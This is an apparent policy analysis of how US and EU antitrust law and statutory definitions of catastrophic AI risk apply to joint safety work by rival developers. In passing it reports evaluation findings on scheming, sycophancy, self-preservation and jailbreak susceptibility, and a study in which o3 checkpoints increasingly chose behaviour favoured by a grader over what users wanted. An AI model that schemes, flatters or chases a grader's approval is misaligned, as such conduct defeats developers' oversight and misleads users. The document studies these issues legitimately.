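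The agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines by early December 2026. They were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). One antitrust expert it surveyed wanted safe harbours back because "bright lines" help lawyers advise clients. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The Chamber's panel was still asking for guidance in November, and one respondent doubted that today's agencies would handle the task better than Congress.

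The agencies could also issue a short statement on AI safety before they finish the general guidelines. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the agencies added targeted statements to the 2000 guidelines, including one during the COVID-19 pandemic. In that statement they promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A similar promise for AI would address the complaint that business review letters take too long.

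### Asking about one project

The two developers could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter about the biological test without waiting for general guidance. The Department's 2020 letter on Avanci's 5G platform, which licenses patents from many owners together, suggests how it might approach the request. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, the Department found the platform unlikely to harm competition, partly because patent owners could still license them independently. The equivalent safeguard for the biological test would be each developer's freedom to decide when to release its model, which would probably matter more than calling the risk catastrophic.

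A definition could still make the request more precise. The Department states its intentions only about the conduct the companies describe, so the companies need to say clearly what the teams will test. If they described the project as biological testing and then began comparing general abilities, they could not rely on the letter to cover the comparison. The Department normally publishes its letters, so other developers could adopt an arrangement it had found acceptable.

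Even a favourable letter leaves some risk, because enforcement priorities can change between administrations or within one, as Felstead notes. In a private lawsuit, the letter might persuade a judge that the project was reasonable, but it would not limit damages. The developers would therefore have good reason to file a research venture notification as well.

### How European competition law would treat the test

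European companies normally decide for themselves whether an agreement complies with Article 101, and if someone challenges it, they must prove that it qualifies for an exemption. EU law has a narrow counterpart to state-action immunity. In a 1997 judgment on French horse-race betting, *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing*, the Court of Justice explained that Article 101 does not apply if legislation leaves companies no room for independent conduct that could restrict competition. The AI Act does not require competitors to test models together, so the two developers could not use this defence.

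Developers would first have to consider whether exchanging information about their models restricted competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, known as the Horizontal Guidelines, list exchanges that can be illegal by their nature, including those about future product characteristics that matter to consumers. An unreleased model's general abilities could fit that description, while its score on a virology test is less likely to influence an ordinary customer. The developers could reduce the legal risk by using a clean team, a small group that sees the results but has no part in commercial decisions. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk could help them decide which results that team needs.

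The EU also exempts whole categories of research agreements. The current regulation, in force since 1 July 2023, defines research to include technical testing of products. It normally exempts an agreement between competitors if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25% when they sign. If their share later rises above that limit, they keep the exemption for two more years. All participants must have full access to the final results, which the two developers could easily arrange. An agreement to limit output or sales generally removes the exemption from the whole contract, so the developers could lose the exemption for their testing as well if they promised to withhold both models.

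If the developers exceeded the 25% limit, they could still rely on the general exemption in Article 101(3). The test could plausibly lead to better safeguards, which would count as technical progress. The developers might find it harder to show that the exchange was indispensable if an independent laboratory could test both models without revealing one company's results to the other.

If a safeguard prevents an epidemic, most of the people it protects are not customers of either developer, which raises the question of whether consumers receive the required fair share of the benefit. American courts would approach that question differently. Under the sustainability chapter of the Horizontal Guidelines, benefits to the public can count when the consumers in the market largely overlap with the people who benefit. For example, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air. The same reasoning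 could apply to chatbot users protected from an epidemic, although the Commission did not write the chapter for AI safety. The AI Act would support the argument because its definition of systemic risk mentions public health.

The developers could also ask the Commission for informal guidance. Under a notice revised in 2022, it can send companies a letter on a new or unresolved question, but the letter does not bind national authorities or courts. A European letter would be of little use in an American lawsuit. The International Center for Law & Economics reports that the Commission supported a group of carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences together. A senior US official called that support "unfortunate" and warned that American law would probably treat similar groups as illegal cartels.

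The Commission may not be especially receptive to joint safety work either. According to Law360, the EU's top antitrust enforcer argued in September 2026 that competition reduces the risks from AI. That view is compatible with joint testing if each company still decides when to release its model, but it would count against companies agreeing to delay releases.

### How stable the terms are

A business review letter or research contract may remain important for years, and the definitions could change in that time. California's annual review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, but it could lead to a change in what counts as one, because the definition depends on the term "frontier model". If California raised the computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer be a frontier model. Its help with a virus would then no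 longer be a catastrophic risk, even though the danger was the same.

California's Department of Technology must consider, when making its recommendations, whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. It must also follow any definition in federal law as far as California's purposes allow. These requirements are useful for antitrust law because rivals need to know before a project starts whether the definitions cover it. But only the legislature can amend the definitions.

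New York can change its rules more quickly. Its new office may adopt regulations to implement the RAISE Act and may consider requiring developers to report more information about safety. It could use these powers to explain what "expert-level assistance" means, but not to rewrite the statutory definition. From 2028, the office may use its annual report to recommend changes to any part of the Act, including the definition of catastrophic risk. In the EU, the Commission can adjust the computing threshold itself, but changing the definition of systemic risk requires new legislation.

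Federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, would have a more sudden effect. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The December 2025 executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, but a successful court challenge or an act of Congress could end the state's power to enforce its rules. Any antitrust immunity that depended on those rules would probably end too. The developers could no longer cite a current state duty as the reason for their test, although they could still show that the duty existed when they began.

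Preemption limits what a state can enforce, so a private contract could still use the words of a preempted definition. The two developers should therefore write out the relevant definitions in full instead of referring to SB 53 "as amended". They could also name the two models they intend to test, so that a new computing threshold would not end the project halfway through. They could use the same description when they notify the antitrust agencies.

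## Whether the definitions cover the safety work that rivals do together

The table below shows whether three definitions cover six real projects, five of which involved competing developers. For SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, it uses the looser phrase from their lists of framework topics, "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Falling outside a definition does not make a project unlawful. A "yes" would bring antitrust protection only under the bill in Congress, and only if that bill passed.

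| Joint project | SB 53 and final RAISE Act | EU Code | Bill in Congress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models for misuse and scheming | Partly: most tests measured tendencies, not capabilities | Mostly: tendencies count towards loss of control | Mostly: a scheming model is harder to oversee |
| The same companies test for false statements | No: accuracy is not a listed route to harm | Probably not: weaker models make false statements too | No: none of the six risks fits |
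| Frontier Model Forum members exchange warnings | Yes for biological weapons; no for hacking that people supervise | Yes for both | Yes for both |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research study reward-seeking | Doubtful: the link to a disaster is indirect | Probably: it bears on loss of control | Probably: it makes models harder to evaluate |
| OpenAI and Anthropic announce weaknesses in cryptography | Mostly no: people would direct most attacks | Yes: the finding could enable large cyberattacks | Probably: it could help someone build a cyber weapon |
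| Forum members detect distillation | No: copying a model is not a listed route | Unclear: a copy without safeguards could add to other risks | Yes, if a listed country is behind it or it creates another listed danger |
| Developers adopt child-safety principles | No: the harm is of a different kind | Probably not: small models pose the danger too | No: none of the six risks fits |

### The 2025 evaluation of each other's models

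OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface and compared them with four of its own models. In one test, researchers put a password in a model's private instructions and tried to trick it into revealing the password. One prompt asked for an acrostic poem that spelled out the password, and Opus 4 wrote a poem about mushrooms instead. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 had perfect scores on this test.

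The other results were mixed. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. In tests for hallucination, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer or user would not approve of. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed the least.

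The companies also looked for self-preservation, flattery of users (sycophancy) and behaviour that could undermine oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model seemed seriously misaligned. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often than o3 did, and some of their answers contained detailed instructions for making drugs.

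California's phrase fits this exercise poorly because it refers to capabilities. The companies mainly wanted to know how often their models misbehaved, and a model may be capable of deceiving its developer but almost never do so. OpenAI said it was exploring such "propensities" and was not estimating how likely they were to cause real-world harm. If a court read California's phrase strictly, a contract that copied it could exclude most of the scheming tests. The parties could avoid this by adding the word "tendencies".

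The EU Code does not have this problem. xAI (2026), the developer of SpaceXAI's Grok models, follows the Code in its current framework and promises to evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The bill in Congress covers anything that could substantially reduce people's ability to oversee a model, a description that fits scheming well.

Some of the tests are hard to classify under any definition. In its first framework under SB 53, xAI (2025) treated sycophancy as a tendency that might increase the risk of losing control of a model. On that view, a test for sycophancy is a test for a catastrophic risk. But OpenAI noted in its report on the exercise that its newer model, GPT-5, had improved on sycophancy and hallucination, presumably because customers care about both. Rivals that compared their models' sycophancy would therefore be comparing product quality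 as well as safety.

Another gap is that none of the three definitions clearly covers a joint effort to stop models from giving instructions for making illegal drugs. These drugs kill many people, but they are not normally chemical weapons, and the deaths do not come from a single incident. The developers could add this work to a contract in one sentence.

### Warnings, copying and cryptography

The Forum's agreement already covers more dangers than the list in California's SB 53. Its members can warn each other that a model might guide a novice through growing a virus, which is a danger under all three definitions. They can also warn each other about criminals who use a model for hacking, which SB 53 excludes if the criminals supervise the model.

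Efforts against distillation fall even further outside SB 53's definitions. The law's list of crimes includes theft by an unsupervised model, but not theft of a model. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. The companies were still unsure what they could lawfully share. Meserole's testimony two months later described the same caution.

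The U.S. Senate bill fits this work much better because its definition of unauthorised access expressly includes "systematic querying" designed to copy a model's capabilities. The bill would let companies exchange the digital fingerprints of suspicious accounts if the copying posed a covered risk. An agreement to close the same accounts might still be treated as a boycott and so fall outside the bill's protection.

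None of the drafters seems to have considered a question raised by a more recent project, Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement on cryptography. The companies announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before announcing them. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public.

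A criminal who learned of such a weakness would probably direct the attack himself, so most of the danger is outside SB 53. The EU Code covers it as cyber offence. The bill would probably protect sharing information about such weaknesses, since they could help someone build an offensive cyber weapon.

The bill's clause on coordinated delay covers limits on AI, and a mathematical method is not AI, so if the two companies agreed to keep their methods secret, they might have to rely on ordinary antitrust law. They would have a fairly good case, because they do not compete to sell ways of breaking encryption. If they also agreed to hold back the models that made the discoveries, the clause would apply, and they would have to notify the Department of Justice first.

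### Reward-seeking and child safety

Basic research is hard to match to a list of disasters, because researchers may not yet know which disasters it will help prevent. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, which studied whether reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards a model for good answers, teaches the model to seek the grader's approval. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader favored one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions chose the behavior the grader favored more often.

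This result matters for safety because a model that only seeks high grades might do well in tests and behave differently when nobody is grading it. But the model in the study did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape. A lawyer could argue that reward-seeking might eventually lead a model to evade control, but this would require several steps that the researchers did not test. The bill is easier to apply because it mentions the ability to "evaluate" a model, and reward-seeking makes evaluations less reliable.

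Apollo is a safety lab that does not compete with OpenAI, so this project raised few antitrust concerns. The same study by OpenAI and Anthropic would raise more, because the researchers would need access to early versions of a rival's model and details of how the rival trained it. The two companies would then have more reason to want a legal basis for working together, but SB 53 would give them only a weak one.

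Child safety is further from all three definitions. In April 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several smaller companies publicly committed to child-safety principles drawn up by the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. Their commitments included removing child sexual abuse material from their training data. This material does terrible harm, but it does not cause mass deaths in a single incident. It could raise questions of fundamental rights under EU law, but small image generators can also produce it, so the danger is not specific to the most advanced models.

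Developers probably don't need a special definition to cooperate on removing this material. No legitimate company competes by offering it, and a plaintiff would struggle to show harm to competition. A joint rule on teenagers' use of chatbots would carry more antitrust risk, because companies do compete for teenage users, and no definition of catastrophic risk would help the companies justify the rule.

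### Whether joint work would drift toward the listed risks

Suppose a company's lawyers approve any call with a rival about biological weapons within an hour but take three weeks to review a call about teenagers and chatbots. Engineers would soon learn which subjects are cleared faster. Joint projects would increasingly deal with biological weapons, even though nobody had decided that the subject mattered more.

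The frameworks that developers have published under SB 53 give some evidence on whether developers narrow their attention to the risks on a legal list. If they do, they might have cut their own frameworks down to California's list after the law took effect. Three developers have published enough to compare.

| Developer | Earlier coverage | Coverage in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Voluntary framework: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement, with more research on long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks | May: all four kinds of weapon, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
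| Anthropic | December 2025: all four kinds of weapon, cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control | July: the same risks and harmful manipulation |
| xAI | December 2025: malicious use and loss of control | June: all four kinds of weapon, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation |

The earlier entry for OpenAI comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), and the entries for Anthropic come from Anthropic's own summaries of its framework. Anthropic did not mention harmful manipulation when it introduced the framework in December 2025, but included it in a description dated 23 July 2026.

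Coverage therefore grew rather than shrinking to the statutory list, but the growth followed another legal list. All three companies now cover the four risks specified in the EU Code, and xAI credits the Code for its categories and for the term "harmful manipulation". *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model framework based on the Code, uses the same four categories, so developers could have written similar documents by following a common source, without consulting each other. The laws cannot explain all of the growth, however, because Google DeepMind had included harmful manipulation in its voluntary framework before SB 53 took effect.

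This evidence partly supports the drift argument. Legal lists seem to influence what companies write about, but a good list can lead them to add a neglected subject as well as to drop one. None of the three companies made child safety or discrimination a main category of its compliance framework. Anthropic studies both, along with election integrity, but describes them separately from the risks in that framework.

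Listing a risk also does not guarantee much work on it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls the company's approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers for it, though it describes three for each of the other risks. OpenAI thinks monitoring a model after release may work better against manipulation than testing it beforehand. That may be right, but it leaves outsiders little to check in the framework.

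xAI's framework became broader and less specific at the same time. In December 2025, xAI said it would release a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also set a maximum dishonesty rate of 1 in 2 on a public test of whether models lie under pressure, which is a lenient standard. The June 2026 version adds harmful manipulation, but its sections on these risks and on when to accept them contain neither number. A comparison that only counted categories would miss this change.

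The frameworks are also indirect evidence of what engineers at rival companies discuss with each other, because each company wrote its own framework about its own risks. A better test would compare the subjects of joint projects before and after a legal list took effect, but no public record of those projects is complete enough.

Companies could limit drift by treating the statutory definition as a minimum, as they already do in their frameworks. xAI's December version covered risks including but "not limited to" catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) publishes its compliance document alongside an older voluntary framework, which it still uses for practices that go beyond the law. The compliance document combines the Californian and European terms under one heading. It uses the EU's description of cyber offence, so it also covers attacks that people supervise, which California's definition omits.

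This solution is harder to use in antitrust law. A company that manages more risks than SB 53 requires still complies with the law. But if an antitrust exemption protects only work on listed risks, and a contract covers risks "including but not limited to" those, the exemption will not protect the additional work. The parties could write two schedules instead. The first would list subjects that fit the statutory definition, and their lawyers would approve calls about those in advance. The second would list additional subjects, such as teenage dependence on chatbots, and briefly describe what the engineers may exchange. The lawyers would still have to review the second schedule, but could do so once a year instead of before every call.

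### How a list could make other work look suspect

A plaintiff might use a statutory list against any project it omits. If Congress named six risks on which competitors may cooperate, the plaintiff could argue that Congress had decided rivals should not cooperate on others, such as child safety or hallucinations. Lawyers often interpret statutes this way, on the principle that naming some things implies excluding others.

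The argument is mistaken because leaving a project out of an exemption does not prohibit it. Schnabel and Crane write in Just Security that coordination beyond the covered risks would be outside the bill's protections and subject to "all existing remedies". Existing law permits a great deal of cooperation. A judge would still have to apply the rule of reason to an unlisted project, and the bill does not change what a plaintiff must prove about it.

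There is no direct evidence yet that a list would have this effect, because Congress has not passed the bill and no court has ruled on how it affects unlisted projects. Some evidence suggests the opposite, since the Forum's members were already reluctant to discuss distillation when no federal list existed. Removing the list would not remove that reluctance. Still, a cautious company lawyer might take a project's absence from the list as a sign that Congress did not consider it important, and question whether it was worth the risk of a lawsuit.

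The AI bill's drafters could answer that question by adding a sentence stating that courts should draw no conclusion about conduct the exemption does not cover. The bill has no clause like the one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which provides that the act does not limit existing information-sharing relationships or prohibit new ones. Opponents of the exemption would lose nothing from the added sentence, because it would not protect any additional conduct.

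A private contract needs a similar sentence. If two developers limited their calls to catastrophic risk and then discussed a gang using chatbots for fraud, a plaintiff could point out that they had broken their own rules. The contract could require separate approval for other safety discussions instead of forbidding them. The developers should then record each approval, because the limit would be meaningless if anyone could use the exception without asking.

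### When capability research counts as risk assessment

To measure a dangerous capability, engineers have to bring it out of the model, which they call elicitation. They try different prompts, give the model tools, remove safeguards and sometimes train it further. If they do this badly, they may conclude that a model can't write malicious code when it could with better instructions. A good risk assessment requires engineers to get the best performance they can from the model, which is also the aim of ordinary product development.

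This pressure continues after the first test. OpenAI's compliance document treats a single attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better techniques may reveal more later. Those techniques include scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and correct its mistakes.

Suppose two developers jointly build scaffolding to test whether their models can find flaws in power-station software. It raises both models' success rate from 20% to 60%. With small changes, the same scaffolding also improves the coding assistants the developers sell. They have learned something important about a catastrophic risk, but they have also developed part of a commercial product together and now compete less to invent better scaffolding.

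This overlap is almost unavoidable for some risk categories. In OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, a model reaches the middle tier partly by being about as effective as a human expert at complex, sustained tasks, for example if it "reliably completes complex end-to-end software projects". Business customers pay for that ability, so two rivals that compared their models against this tier would learn how good each other's next coding product was, even if both sincerely wanted to know whether the models might escape control.

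The bill in Congress would protect a wide range of joint safety work. This includes evaluating and testing for covered risks, including some kinds of self-improvement, and companies could lend each other staff, data and hardware to do it. The bill's limits on using that help for other purposes are easier to apply to data than to people, since an engineer who learns a better way to prompt a model will remember it when doing other work.

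The 2025 evaluation, in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, offers little evidence that companies have relabelled capability research as safety work. Each company mostly used its existing tests with few changes, and OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public interface. The companies relaxed some external safeguards for each other, which is different from jointly building better elicitation tools. Future projects may go further, because OpenAI concluded that more standardised scaffolding would make such tests easier to run.

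Limits on use are the best available safeguard, especially if they reduce what the companies exchange. For many purposes, a company only needs to know whether a rival's model passed an agreed level. It doesn't need the prompts, scaffolding or full scores. A government testing institute could keep the common scaffolding, run it on each model and send the detailed results only to that model's developer. OpenAI's report on the exercise describes the American and British institutes as particularly useful for this kind of shared infrastructure.

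OpenAI also noted that its greater familiarity with its own models made it hard to compare them fairly with Anthropic's. An institute would know less about each model than its developer does, so it might miss a capability that a determined criminal would later find. Developers could reduce this problem by sending engineers to help the institute test their own models, without letting those engineers see the rival's results.

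### Small developers and open-weight models

A definition borrowed from SB 53 would include that law's computing threshold unless the drafter removed it. A large developer could then rely on the definition when discussing its newest model with a rival, but a start-up with an equally dangerous model below the threshold could not.

The threshold is a poor guide to which developers have useful information. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded it. Models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, fell below it. But tests by a US government centre suggested that they were much easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineers might learn more from studying those weaknesses than from studying another well-protected model.

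The revenue test for large developers would leave out more companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies meet it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that had already voluntarily published policies on severe risks. If the Brookings estimate is right, at least four of the twelve are not large developers under SB 53, and an exemption limited to large developers would exclude them.

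Open-weight models are especially important because dangerous capabilities reach them quickly. Schnabel and Crane cite an estimate by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Once developers publish a model's weights, users can cheaply train away its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A warning is therefore more useful before publication than afterwards, when nobody can recall the copies.

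A threshold that determines which developers have safety duties can also determine which ones share safety information. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's. The framework lowers the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, but covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. It also proposes channels for covered developers to report distillation attacks to the government and to "other Covered Developers". A start-up below both financial thresholds could be targeted by the same attackers without having received the report.

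Anthropic did not propose this framework as an antitrust exemption, and it recommends that compliance with a federal regime not create immunity or a safe harbour under state law. But its plan for distillation reports shows how easily a category written to impose duties can also be used to decide who may take part in joint work.

The simplest solution is to drop the thresholds, as the bill in Congress does. Two developers that prefer SB 53's terms could keep its list of dangers and name the models they intend to discuss, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them.

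However, removing a legal barrier would not make large companies include anyone. Schnabel and Crane point out that SpaceXAI and the start-ups are outside the Forum, although Anthropic reports that the Forum announced in 2026 that it planned to share information with more organisations. Published guidance already reaches more companies than private warnings do. In December 2025, xAI said the Forum's best practices on adversarial testing had influenced its own work, although SpaceXAI is not a member.

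Congress or the antitrust agencies could make openness a condition of protection. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends favourable treatment for joint safety standards that remain "open and nondiscriminatory". That condition suits a published test, which any developer can use. It is harder to apply to an urgent warning about a jailbreak, because each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Companies could send the full details to developers whose models have the weakness, and send everyone else the fix without the prompt that revealed it.
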